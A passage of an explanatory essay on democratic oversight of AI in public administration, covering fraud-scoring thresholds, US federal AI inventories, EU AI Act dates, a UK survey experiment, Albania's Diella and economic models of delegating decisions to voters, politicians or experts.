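# Democratic control of AI-assisted public administration: referenda, elected oversight and technical complexity

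## What AI-assisted administration is and who might control it

AI-assisted administration is government work in which an AI system drafts, recommends or makes decisions under public authority. Most of it is routine office work. For example, a system might rank welfare claims for a fraud check, select travellers for further checks at a border, or summarise a patient's file at a veterans' hospital. Public bodies have used computers for such work for decades, but the newer systems are more numerous, and fewer people outside the agency, and sometimes inside it, can check how they reach a result.

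In a democracy, voters authorize such decisions indirectly, by electing legislators who pass the statutes that officials carry out. Democratic control means, at a minimum, that voters and their elected representatives can find out what a system does, change it and stop it. This was difficult long before AI. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) dates the difficulty in the United States to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. He calls it the capability-accountability trap, in which expertise makes government more capable but also harder for courts, legislators and the public to oversee.

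### One claim, from statute to appeal

An imaginary claimant, Ana, loses her job and applies for a housing allowance. By statute, the allowance is for people in "genuine need" and the agency must prevent fraud. The legislature decides little more than that. Even at this stage, legislative staff can use AI by asking a language model (a system trained on text to write prose in reply to instructions) to draft clauses or check the bill against existing law.

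Next the agency writes a rule that turns "genuine need" into an income ceiling and a list of documents. US agencies usually have to publish a draft and address public comments. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision of an air-quality standard, which took three years to change one number and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. An agency facing that many comments has an obvious reason to use a language model to sort them and draft replies.

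Then somebody, often a contractor, writes the model specification, which sets what the software should predict and from which data. Suppose the agency wants to predict fraud. Its old files record fraud only where an investigator looked and found something, so a model trained on them partly learns whom investigators used to suspect. Software that learns nothing from data can go wrong at this step too. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six consecutive months. The rule looks neutral but may discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

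The model gives each claim a score, and the agency must choose a threshold above which the system flags or refuses a case. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. With a high threshold, the system flags 3,000 claims and catches 1,200 frauds, so 1,800 honest people come under suspicion. With a lower threshold, it flags 8,000 claims and catches 1,700 frauds, so the number of honest people under suspicion rises to 6,300. The lower threshold therefore catches 500 more frauds but puts 4,500 more honest people under suspicion, or nine for each extra fraud caught.

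Whether those figures are right is a technical judgement about what is true or what will work, but whether nine false accusations per fraud is acceptable is a value choice about which outcomes matter and how much. The statute does not address that choice, and in practice an analyst who thinks of the threshold as a software setting may make it.

Ana's claim scores just above the threshold. Depending on the system's design, either a caseworker reads her file with a warning attached, or the system suspends her payment and sends the letter itself.

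Finally, Ana appeals. The reviewer may have an AI summary of the file and an AI draft of the reply, and if both draw on the score Ana is disputing, the appeal can repeat the mistake. According to Caputo, administrative law makes expert decisions reviewable by requiring agencies to keep a record, give reasons and disclose what a reviewer needs. The deeper problem is that a score of 0.7 on its own provides very little of this information.

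### Drafting, recommending, deciding, acting

Some AI systems draft text for an official to sign, such as a decision letter. Others recommend, giving the official a score or a proposed outcome. Some decide alone, for example by stopping a payment without an official reviewing the case. Agentic systems act over many steps, choosing each one in light of the last. An agentic system might open a claimant's file, query the tax database, write to the claimant's landlord and close the case. It can be hard to keep "a human in the loop" of such a system, because there may be no single decision for the human to approve.

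The role of a system tells an overseer only half of what matters. As Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a system that merely suggests might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of argument, and these raise different problems. They sort systems by build:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but in a form that a person can read, such as a short table of points.
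- Black-box systems learn rules that even specialists cannot read off.
- General-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, take on almost any task that someone can describe in words.
- Agentic systems carry out a chain of actions towards a goal.

A legislator's staff could argue about a points table line by line. With a black box, they have to rely on tests of its results, and therefore on whoever designed the tests. But thousands of hand-written rules can also interact in ways that nobody can follow, and even a rule that everyone can see can do harm, as the six-month rule does.

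Evidence about one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, and researchers are often careless about this. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed recent, highly cited papers on public administration and found that 31% used one type of system as motivation but studied a different one. In 41%, the conclusions were broader than the system studied could support.

### How much of it there is

US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. The 2025 inventory, which OMB completed in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 from the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, with 447,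 followed by NASA with 425.

The total's growth rate is less clear. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, with 56 agencies reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise and 41 agencies, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,140. The two sources agree on the 2025 total but use different 2024 baselines, perhaps from earlier and later editions of that year's list. Neither percentage reliably measures growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in one year, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that a change in reporting caused the increase.

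The total also includes plans, pilots and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted, about half of the total. Entries can range from an experiment that affects nobody to a system that screens every claim an agency receives. The Social Security Administration, whose work is closest to Ana's case, has 17 entries that support services and benefits processing.

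The inventory also omits some systems and uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report. For many uses of off-the-shelf software that are not high-impact, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies only to certify that the uses exist. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which has governed federal use of AI since April 2025, also excludes from its definition of AI any system whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. The six-month rule would therefore never appear in the inventory, no matter how many people were turned away under it.

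Under the memorandum, an AI use is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. When a system only makes recommendations, an agency can almost always say that the caseworker's judgement was the real basis. In 110 cases, agencies concluded that a use the rules presume to be high-impact was not. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many of them gave this reason, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Her report also contains some evidence against wholesale relabelling. Among the uses she could match across both years, 85% of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 kept a high-impact label in 2025. Still, the count of 445 high-impact uses is probably a minimum.

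Other governments use AI for much the same work. *Political Machines*, a Global Observatory essay by Eduardo Albrecht of Mercy University, describes systems in policing, welfare and border control on several continents. It cites studies by the research group AlgorithmWatch, which found meaningful transparency measures in very few of the government systems it surveyed.

### Who could control it

The American rules for high-impact uses of AI are fairly demanding as written. An agency must test a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, keep a human responsible, and stop using the AI if it cannot comply. Nearly all of this happens inside the executive branch. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the "independent" reviewer of the impact assessment works for the same agency and need only have stayed out of the system's development. Agencies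 must publish their AI inventories and summaries of their waivers, which give outsiders some information, though not always much. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

Voters and the people they elect have other means of control. Under legislative approval, an elected body votes before an agency buys or switches on a system, and it can attach conditions or refuse the money. In a legislative inquiry, a committee calls for documents and questions officials and contractors, usually after something has gone wrong. Voters can also elect regulators to supervise an industry or a public function, as some US states do for insurance and electricity. All three are forms of elected oversight, and they depend on politicians or regulators having the time and staff to understand the systems.

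The public can also act more directly. In a popular initiative, citizens draft a proposal and put it to a public vote by gathering enough signatures. A referendum is a public vote on a law or question, held because the constitution requires it, the government calls it or a petition forces it. A citizens' panel is a group chosen by lot that hears evidence and reports on a public question. Its members have time to learn about the question, which most voters lack, but their report is usually not binding.

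### One person's appeal

All of these instruments act on a whole system, while Ana's right of appeal acts on one decision and is easily mistaken for that broader protection. At the lower threshold, 6,300 honest people are under suspicion. If one in ten appeals and every appeal succeeds, the agency corrects 630 cases. The other 5,670 remain uncorrected, and the agency applies the same threshold to next year's claims. A legislature that raised the threshold would help thousands of people without reviewing their individual cases, but it might still leave Ana's case wrong.

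Individual challenges sometimes end the use of a system. Albrecht recounts that Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically calculated alleged welfare overpayments, ran for years before legal challenges exposed its flaws. Finding design errors this way is slow and expensive, and it depends on claimants who can get to court.

In the United States, the OMB memorandum tells agencies to give people affected by high-impact uses a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". European law goes further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A national law can authorise such decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, and a welfare agency would rely on this exception. If a caseworker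 really weighs the score against the rest of Ana's file, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision is not based solely on automated processing.

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. When a system on the Act's high-risk list is used in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 86 entitles the person affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from high-risk status, but never if they profile people, as fraud scoring systems do.

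The AI Act's dates are confusing, partly because EU laws often enter into force before they apply. Regulators can enforce a duty only from its application date, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

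| Application date | What applies to a benefits agency in the EU |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans, including the ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk systems, benefits systems among them |
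| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, sets no separate date for Article 86, so on a plain reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. It is uncertain how much a claimant could gain from Article 86 before then.

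Older systems have even longer to comply. If a benefits agency starts scoring claims with an AI system before December 2027 and does not significantly change the system's design, it does not have to meet the high-risk duties until 2 August 2030.

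## What is handed over when an AI system applies the law

A legislature that writes "genuine need" into a statute and leaves the rest to an agency hands over some power along with the task. The agency will know the files better than the legislature does, and may have somewhat different aims. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling someone who acts for you and knows more than you do. The legislature is the principal here and the agency is its agent, but the legislature is also an agent of the voters, and the agency becomes a principal when it hires a contractor to write software.

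Principals normally control agents by choosing them carefully, giving them clear instructions, checking their work and replacing them if they do badly. An AI system that scores claims adds another agent to the chain of delegation, and most of these methods work less well on it. Its instructions consist partly of old case files, and checking its work may take statisticians whom the legislature does not employ. Software is also unaffected by the threat of dismissal, which might make a careless official take more care.

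In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ask how well standard principal-agent theory fits AI. The theory assumes that the agent's actions matter to the principal, who cannot observe them and must judge by results. It also assumes that the agent has its own interests, that a single principal sets the terms and can dictate the contract, and that both sides know the rules and respond to them rationally.

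The first two assumptions clearly hold for a fraud model. The third does not hold literally, because software has no interests and cannot slack off. Wuttke and colleagues reply that its output can still diverge from what the principal wanted because of biased data, a badly specified model or a vague goal. The last assumption is also doubtful. Governments often buy standard software on the vendor's terms, and a government that has dismissed the staff who did the work by hand can't credibly threaten to stop using it.

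Treating the software as the agent is useful up to a point, but it can hide the agents who, unlike the software, have interests. The contractor wants to renew the licence, and the head of the agency wants savings to show the minister. Ordinary sanctions work on both, provided that somebody remembers to examine their role.

### Understanding, reversing and challenging

Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions in handing public tasks to AI. Assessability concerns whether the principal can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency concerns whether the principal can still take the task back. Contestability concerns whether anyone can challenge a decision and get it changed.

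An AI system can raise one of these tensions without raising the others. A points table that fits on one page is easy to understand, but an agency that has relied on it for ten years may have nobody left who can assess a claim without it. An opaque model in a three-month pilot is hard to understand but easy to switch off, because the caseworkers are still in their jobs. A legislature that requires AI to be explainable therefore addresses one tension and may leave the other two unresolved.

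Contestability is the easiest to provide formally. Ana, whose housing claim scored just above the threshold, has a right of appeal. But her appeal is less likely to succeed if the official who hears it has two hundred other files to get through and tends to accept what the software recommends, a habit researchers call automation bias.

### What 1,198 people in Britain said

Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to find out how people react to these tensions. They recruited participants from the online panel Prolific, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each participant read and rated three short descriptions of government tasks, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail, for a total of 3,594 ratings. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

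For each task, participants read one of five versions, assigned at random. In the first, people do the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In the second, AI does all or part of it, faster and more consistently. The other three repeat the second and add a problem. In the dependency version of the welfare text, for example, the agency has laid off so many officials that nobody can find the cause of systematic errors in the claims of self-employed people.

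Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

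In the second row, efficient AI raised trust by half a point (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.62), but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points (0.24 to 0.48). People seem to have liked the faster service but still felt they had lost some control.

Reading about the problems had much larger effects on the sense of control, between 0.84 and 0.89 standard deviations. When officials did the work, about 45% of ratings were above the midpoint of the lost-control scale, compared with almost 82% in the dependency version. About 45% of those who read the version without AI wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about its benefits, perhaps because the second group already had what they wanted. In the three problem versions, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less.

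The results for welfare alone are weaker, which matters because welfare is the task closest to Ana's case. Dependency lowered trust by 0.24 points and poor contestability lowered it by 0.20, but neither effect was statistically significant. The increase in the sense of lost control from the benefits-only version also fell just short of statistical significance, although Wuttke and colleagues describe that finding as robust across all three tasks. Each of the three problems did raise the sense of lost control in welfare by more than a point.

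A more serious weakness of the design is that no version describes human officials with the same faults as the problem versions, which include mass layoffs, secretive manufacturers and ineffective appeals. Readers would presumably also have felt a loss of control if they had read about a welfare office run entirely by people, with secret criteria and no working appeal. The experiment is good evidence that people mind these faults, but weaker evidence that they mind them more when AI causes them.

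### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear that what they call "failure by success" could happen over time. Suppose an AI system works well in its first year. Claims that took six weeks now take two days, and complaints fall. The agency reasonably extends the system to other benefits and stops replacing caseworkers who retire. Five years later, the economy has changed and the model has started to refuse people it should accept, but the agency has neither the staff to process claims by hand nor the expertise to say what went wrong. The agency would have kept its caseworkers if the system had performed badly at the start.

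Public support can erode in the same way. People may welcome the faster service, then lose trust in both the government and the software when they learn how hard the system is to understand or undo.

The experiment bears only on this second process, and only indirectly, because it compares people who read different texts on the same day and does not follow anyone through years of using a service. Wuttke and colleagues accept that direct evidence is limited because governments are still early in adopting AI. They used people who read the problem versions as a stand-in for a better-informed future public. The first process would leave traces in payrolls and contracts, so an auditor could look for it now by asking each agency how long it could keep paying claims with its AI switched off.

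They also recommend that governments talk openly about how they are managing these risks. That is good advice on other grounds, but the experiment did not test it. No version describes a government that admits a problem and fixes it, so nobody knows how much of the lost trust would return.

### An older trap

Caputo describes a more general version of the same worry, the capability-accountability trap, in which expertise makes government harder to oversee. This problem is much older than AI. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the US Supreme Court's deliberations over a 1984 case on air pollution rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

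Caputo uses the term "scrutability" for how easily outsiders can make sense of what government does. It has two parts. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can tell which official or institution made it. A government can have one without the other. For example, Ana may know that the housing agency refused her claim but not why.

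The usual remedy has been more procedure, but Caputo argues that procedure has become part of the problem. Each record or reason that an agency must produce makes one decision easier to review, but together these requirements make government slower and harder to follow. He calls this burden a "scrutability tax". The air-quality revision that took three years came with a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires a "concise general statement".

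Caputo reads recent Supreme Court decisions as an attempt to make government simpler. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters can now see more easily whom to blame, but the change does not help them understand an emissions model or a fraud score. Caputo also thinks it deprives the government of expertise it needs.

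Wuttke and colleagues see AI as an unusually opaque expert, so they think it tightens the trap. Caputo thinks it could also loosen the trap if courts and legislators use AI to search a huge record and test the assumptions in it, and if the law requires agencies to document and audit their own systems. Both could be right, since the first effect comes from the agency's AI and the second from the overseer's. The net effect would depend a good deal on who gets the better tools. A committee with two part-time staff would not catch up with a large agency just because it can buy the same technology.

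### Thirteen innocent people per fraud

Even a perfectly informed committee would have to decide what it wanted. Suppose another agency screens 100,000 claims, 2,000 fraudulent and 98,000 honest, and its contractor offers two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,800 | 1,960 |
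| Innocent share of everyone flagged | 86% | 66% |
| Claims classified correctly | 89.8% | 97.0% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 600 more frauds and flags 7,840 more innocent people, or about 13 for each extra fraud. The agency can't decide whether to make this change by comparing accuracy. The high threshold is more accurate than the low one, but a system that flagged nobody would be more accurate than either, at 98%, and would catch no fraud.

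To choose a threshold, the agency has to compare the harm of missing one fraud (*F*) with the harm of flagging one innocent person (*H*). The low threshold is better if 600 × *F* is greater than 7,840 × *H*, or if *F* is more than about 13 times *H*. If the average fraud costs the public €2,600, the low threshold makes sense only if a wrongful flag counts for less than about €200.

That comparison depends partly on technical judgement. Statisticians can estimate how many frauds each threshold catches, how much money a typical fraud involves, how long an innocent person waits for payment after being flagged, and whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. Any of these estimates can be wrong, and better data would reveal the errors.

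No data could show how much a month without rent money matters compared with €2,600 of public funds. That is a value choice, and so is the decision to add up harms to different people at all. Someone might reasonably think that the state should never knowingly put 13 innocent people under suspicion to catch one more cheat, however the harms add up. Deciding whether to accept a threshold that flags fewer people in total but twice as many single parents is also a value choice.

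A few questions are both technical and political. Before anyone trains the model, somebody has to decide which old cases count as fraud. The contractor sees this as data cleaning, but it also determines whom the agency treats as a suspect. If the fraud label includes people who made honest mistakes on a confusing form, the model will learn to flag others who make such mistakes.

The technical side is less certain than it looks in the table. The agency knows how many frauds it caught, but it can only estimate how many it missed, by checking a random sample of the claims the system let through. At the low threshold there are 88,600 such claims, 400 of them fraudulent, so a check of 1,000 files would find four or five frauds on average. By chance it could easily find two or eight, and the agency would then estimate that it had missed about 180 or 710 frauds.

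A change in the facts can also alter the consequences of a value choice. Suppose that fraud falls by half, to 1,000 cases in 100,000, while the software catches the same share of frauds and flags the same share of honest people. The low threshold now catches 300 more frauds than the high one and flags 7,920 more innocent people, or about 26 for each extra fraud. A legislature that had accepted 13 innocent people flagged for each extra fraud would now be getting 26, even though nobody had changed the software. It would do better to approve a limit on that ratio than a threshold, and to have someone outside the agency measure the ratio every year.

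### Does a correct decision also need a reason?

Some political philosophers would object to letting the model decide claims even if the contractor improved it until it made fewer mistakes than any caseworker. In their view, accurate machine learning can still undermine democratic legitimacy, because a public authority owes people more than the correct result. A trial decided by a coin toss would be a disgrace even if the man it convicted was guilty.

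The argument builds on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people have an interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. Officials get their authority from carrying out what the legislature decided. Citizens can check that officials are doing this only if each decision has a reason that connects the law to the facts of the case, and the people affected have access to that reason.

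Machine learning makes both requirements hard to meet. A police officer can fine a driver because a camera measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports car owners often speed, even if the statistics are excellent. A fraud score resembles the second reason because it measures how similar Ana's file is to the files of people whom investigators once caught. It doesn't identify anything she did. If the model is a black box or the vendor keeps it secret, Ana also can't find out which similarity counted against her.

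Language models complicate this a little, because they can write Ana a clear and courteous letter that gives reasons. The letter helps her only if those reasons actually led to the refusal. If a score led to it and the language model wrote a justification afterwards, she is worse off than with no letter, because she will argue against the wrong reasons in her appeal.

The argument for using algorithms starts from results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from following what people choose, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. On this view, algorithms could make government more legitimate by treating similar cases alike and showing voters what their policies do. For instance, a model of asylum decisions could estimate how many people a proposed rule would send back to torture, so voters and ministers would have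 to consider that number before adopting the rule.

This argument is a strong reply to the first one, because the model should be compared with actual caseworkers. They can be inconsistent and tired, and the reasons they write down are not always the reasons they had. Suppose that caseworkers choosing files by instinct catch the same 1,000 frauds as the model does at its high threshold, but put 5,000 innocent people under suspicion where the model flags 1,960. Refusing to use the model for the sake of a better kind of reason would then mean 3,040 more people wrongly suspected every year, and it would be hard to explain that to them.

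But judging a system by its results still requires a value choice. Someone who says that the low threshold gives better results has already decided that catching one fraud outweighs 13 wrongful flags, and appealing to output legitimacy doesn't establish who was entitled to decide that. Defenders of algorithmic government mostly accept something like this. They want parliaments to control which questions go to an algorithm, and they want people to be able to understand and contest its output.

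The philosophers, too, concede that nothing is lost when software takes over a step that nobody used to explain, such as matching a driver's face to a photograph. They also allow that an opaque model may be legitimate if the authority gives public reasons for adopting it and people can appeal to a body that does not use machine learning. This second concession is large because it may replace the reason Ana could claim for her own refusal with a reason for the agency's choice of software.

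Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the score does. If a high score only sends a file to a caseworker, who must find evidence before refusing anything, Ana gets a proper reason for any refusal and the agency still benefits from the model. If the score stops her payment, she loses money because she resembles other people, and the model's good average results do little to justify that to her. The first use can easily turn into the second, because caseworkers under pressure start to treat a flag as evidence. Suspicion alone can be ruinous, as thousands of Dutch parents found in the childcare benefits scandal.

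### Who answers for Diella?

Albania has gone further than most countries in announcing that AI would make decisions. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Earlier that year, Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and his government gave no details of how humans would oversee it.

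The plans looked different fourteen months later, on 17 November 2026, when *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a system in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders need not collect the same papers every time. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

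None of these announcements describes Diella choosing a winning bid. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, which cites the head of AI at the state's information technology agency, also says the government will not leave procurement to Diella alone. So the "minister" is currently a portal assistant with a planned role in drafting and recommending, and human officials still decide who wins contracts.

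Legally, Diella isn't a minister either. DW reports that Diella was missing from the official cabinet list and that Albania's constitution requires government members to be natural persons. A presidential decree instead gave Rama responsibility for what AI World translates as the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) noted at the time that it was unclear whether parliament would vote on the post.

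The opposition went to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for the AI's decisions. Its leader, Sali Berisha, asked in parliament, "Who will control Diella?", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*. On paper, the decree clearly puts Rama in control, which provides a fair amount of what Caputo calls responsibility scrutability. This is uncomfortable because the system was meant to keep politicians away from public contracts, and Rama is the most powerful politician in the country.

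The researcher and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia raised a different worry with Arab News. Politicians take responsibility for their decisions, he argued, but nobody can go against a machine that people believe is perfect. Rama had encouraged that belief by promising tenders that were "100% incorruptible". The people who write the software's criteria, choose its data or enter the bids can still take bribes.

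The people behind Diella have since come under scrutiny. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania* reports lawsuits over Diella and corruption investigations involving its creators. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, relaying the work of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the agency that built it is under investigation over rigged tenders. Investigations do not prove guilt, but these concern the people whom talk of incorruptible software leaves out.

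Rama has made a partial concession to his critics. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says that, contrary to the first plan, the process will not end on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. A losing bidder could then check the whole file to see whether the winner met the published criteria. It would be harder to see why the AI had rated one company a greater risk than another, unless the government also publishes how it calculates risk. It is unclear from the announcements whether the government will do so.

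## Which decisions suit voters, elected officials or appointed experts

Voters could decide in a referendum how many innocent claimants an agency may flag for each fraud it catches, or they could leave that limit to an elected official or an appointed expert. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of choice. The model leaves out a lot of real politics, but it shows what would have to be true for each arrangement to work best.

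### Two decisions, three ways to make them

In the model, the public faces two successive decisions, each with two options. One option is better for the public, but voters do not know for certain which. The option they favour, the popular one, is right with probability *p*, which is at least one half. Maskin and Tirole expect *p* to be lower on technical questions and higher on familiar ones, including most questions of basic values.

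An official always knows which option is better, but voters can't tell whether she wants it. With probability *π*, she shares the public's aims. Otherwise she prefers the worse option, perhaps because it suits an interest group. She wants to get her way because she wants to be remembered for it, and she also likes being in office.

Under a referendum, voters choose the popular option in both decisions. A "politician" makes the first decision and then stands for re-election, and the winner makes the second. A "judge" makes both decisions, and nobody can remove her in between. Maskin and Tirole use "judge" for any official whose job is safe whatever she decides, so the tenured head of a benefits agency would count as one.

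Suppose that the popular option is right with probability *p* = 60% and that a judge shares the public's aims with probability *π* = 80%. If she always acts on her aims, she makes the right decision 80% of the time, and voters should leave it to her. If *π* falls to 50%, she is right only half the time, and voters do better by deciding for themselves. She knows as much as before, but she is now as likely to use her knowledge against the public as for it. The choice between a referendum and a judge therefore depends only on whether *p* or *π* is larger.

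### Why politicians pander

Elections often fail to combine the advantages of public control and expert judgment. A politician who values her job more than getting her way on the first decision will choose the popular option regardless of what she knows, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. Even a politician who shares the public's aims does this. She may know that the unpopular option is better, but voters will not find out before the election and would take her choosing it as a sign that she does not share their aims.

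When every politician panders, the first decision follows the voters' own guess about what is best, and voters learn nothing about the person who will make the second. On average, the results are no better than those of a referendum or a judge, whichever does better.

Elections are more useful if the politician cares more about the decision than about her job, because her choice then reveals something about her. Suppose there are 100 such politicians, 80 of whom share the public's aims, and *p* is still 60%. On average, 56 choose the popular option, of whom 48 share the public's aims, and 44 choose the unpopular option, of whom 32 do. Voters keep the first group and replace the second, so they dismiss 32 people who made the right decision to remove 12 who didn't. This is still slightly worthwhile, because 80% of the replacements share the public's aims, compared with 73% of the people they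 replace.

The table gives the average number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | 80% of officials share the public's aims | 50% share them |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A judge | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| A politician who panders | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| A politician who follows her own aims | 1.63 | 1.05 |

Maskin and Tirole think politicians are less likely to pander on major decisions, such as whether to go to war, because more of their legacy is at stake. They conclude that elected officials are better than judges for the most important decisions, although a referendum may be better still.

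Technical decisions are different because they require study. In an extension of the model, an official learns which option is better only by spending effort or money, but a politician can pander without doing so. With *p* at 60%, a judge will study the question if the cost is less than 40% of what getting her way is worth to her. By the same formulas, a politician who shares the public's aims, and who values staying in office half as much as getting her way, will stop studying the question when the cost reaches somewhere between 20% and 25% of what getting her way is worth. Maskin and Tirole therefore suggest leaving highly technical decisions to judges or appointed bureaucrats.

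A fraud threshold is both important and technical, so these two pieces of advice conflict. Using the model to choose between them requires values for *p* and *π*, and nobody can measure how likely a particular official is to share the public's aims.

### What voters find out before the next election

The table covers the case where voters learn nothing about the results of the first decision before they vote. If voters might learn whether that decision was right, the politician's ambition can start to benefit them.

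Suppose a politician values staying in office twice as much as getting her way, and voters have a better than even chance of finding out whether her first decision was right. In the model, she then makes the right first decision even if she doesn't share the public's aims, because she would probably lose her job after a wrong one. If half of all officials share the public's aims, voters can expect 1.5 right decisions out of two, which is better than any result in the right-hand column of the table.

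With fraud screening, though, voters find out about some results much sooner than others. An agency has good reason to announce the money it recovers. A claimant who waits a month for her rent money knows that the system got her case wrong, but most voters never hear about her. Hardly anybody notices a fraud that the system missed. A politician in charge of the threshold would therefore want large recoveries to announce, at least until a scandal broke. A published yearly outside check would give the politician a reason to care about wrongly delayed claims and missed fraud too.

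Maskin and Tirole also tentatively suggest that bodies that check on elected officials, such as the US General Accounting Office, are usually unelected because elected checkers would be tempted to pander too. If so, it makes more sense to elect the people who choose the threshold than the people who measure its effects.

### When most voters will never be flagged

The model so far assumes that all voters want the same thing. This assumption fits welfare fraud poorly, since most voters will never claim a housing allowance and a strict system harms them little. In another version, the majority knows that one option suits it better and the minority knows that it is better served by the other. The uncertainty is about whose interests weigh more overall.

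For example, suppose a strict rule produces a net gain of 1 in 70% of cases, but severely harms the minority in the other 30%, for a net loss of 3 each time. A referendum always adopts the rule, for an average result of −0.2, which is worse than never adopting it. An official who weighed everyone's interests fairly would adopt it only when it produced a net gain, for an average of 0.7.

Not all officials are like that. If half of them side with the majority, a fifth side with the minority and the rest weigh both fairly, a judge drawn at random from them produces an average of 0.11, which is modest but better than the referendum's result.

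Maskin and Tirole find that referenda do best when the minority has little to lose, judges do best when a majority decision is likely to hurt a minority badly, and politicians can do best in between. They interpret the US Constitution as sorting cases this way, since a claim that a law violates a constitutional right goes to the courts. For benefits, this is a reason to let courts enforce some protections that neither a referendum nor an elected official can remove, such as a right not to lose payments because of a score alone.

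### Impressing colleagues or impressing voters

Real regulators lack a judge's complete job security, and they usually care what other experts think of them. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares a politician who wants to win the next election with a top bureaucrat who wants professional peers and future employers to think highly of his ability. In the paper's model, results depend on ability, effort and luck, but outsiders see only the results.

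The bureaucrat gains from every improvement in his apparent ability, while the politician needs only to do well enough to win. This matters most on difficult tasks, where some people are much better than others. If luck and ability both have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, ability accounts for half of the variation in results, so peers credit the bureaucrat with half of any extra performance. If the variance of ability rises to 3, they credit him with three quarters, and his incentive to work hard rises by half.

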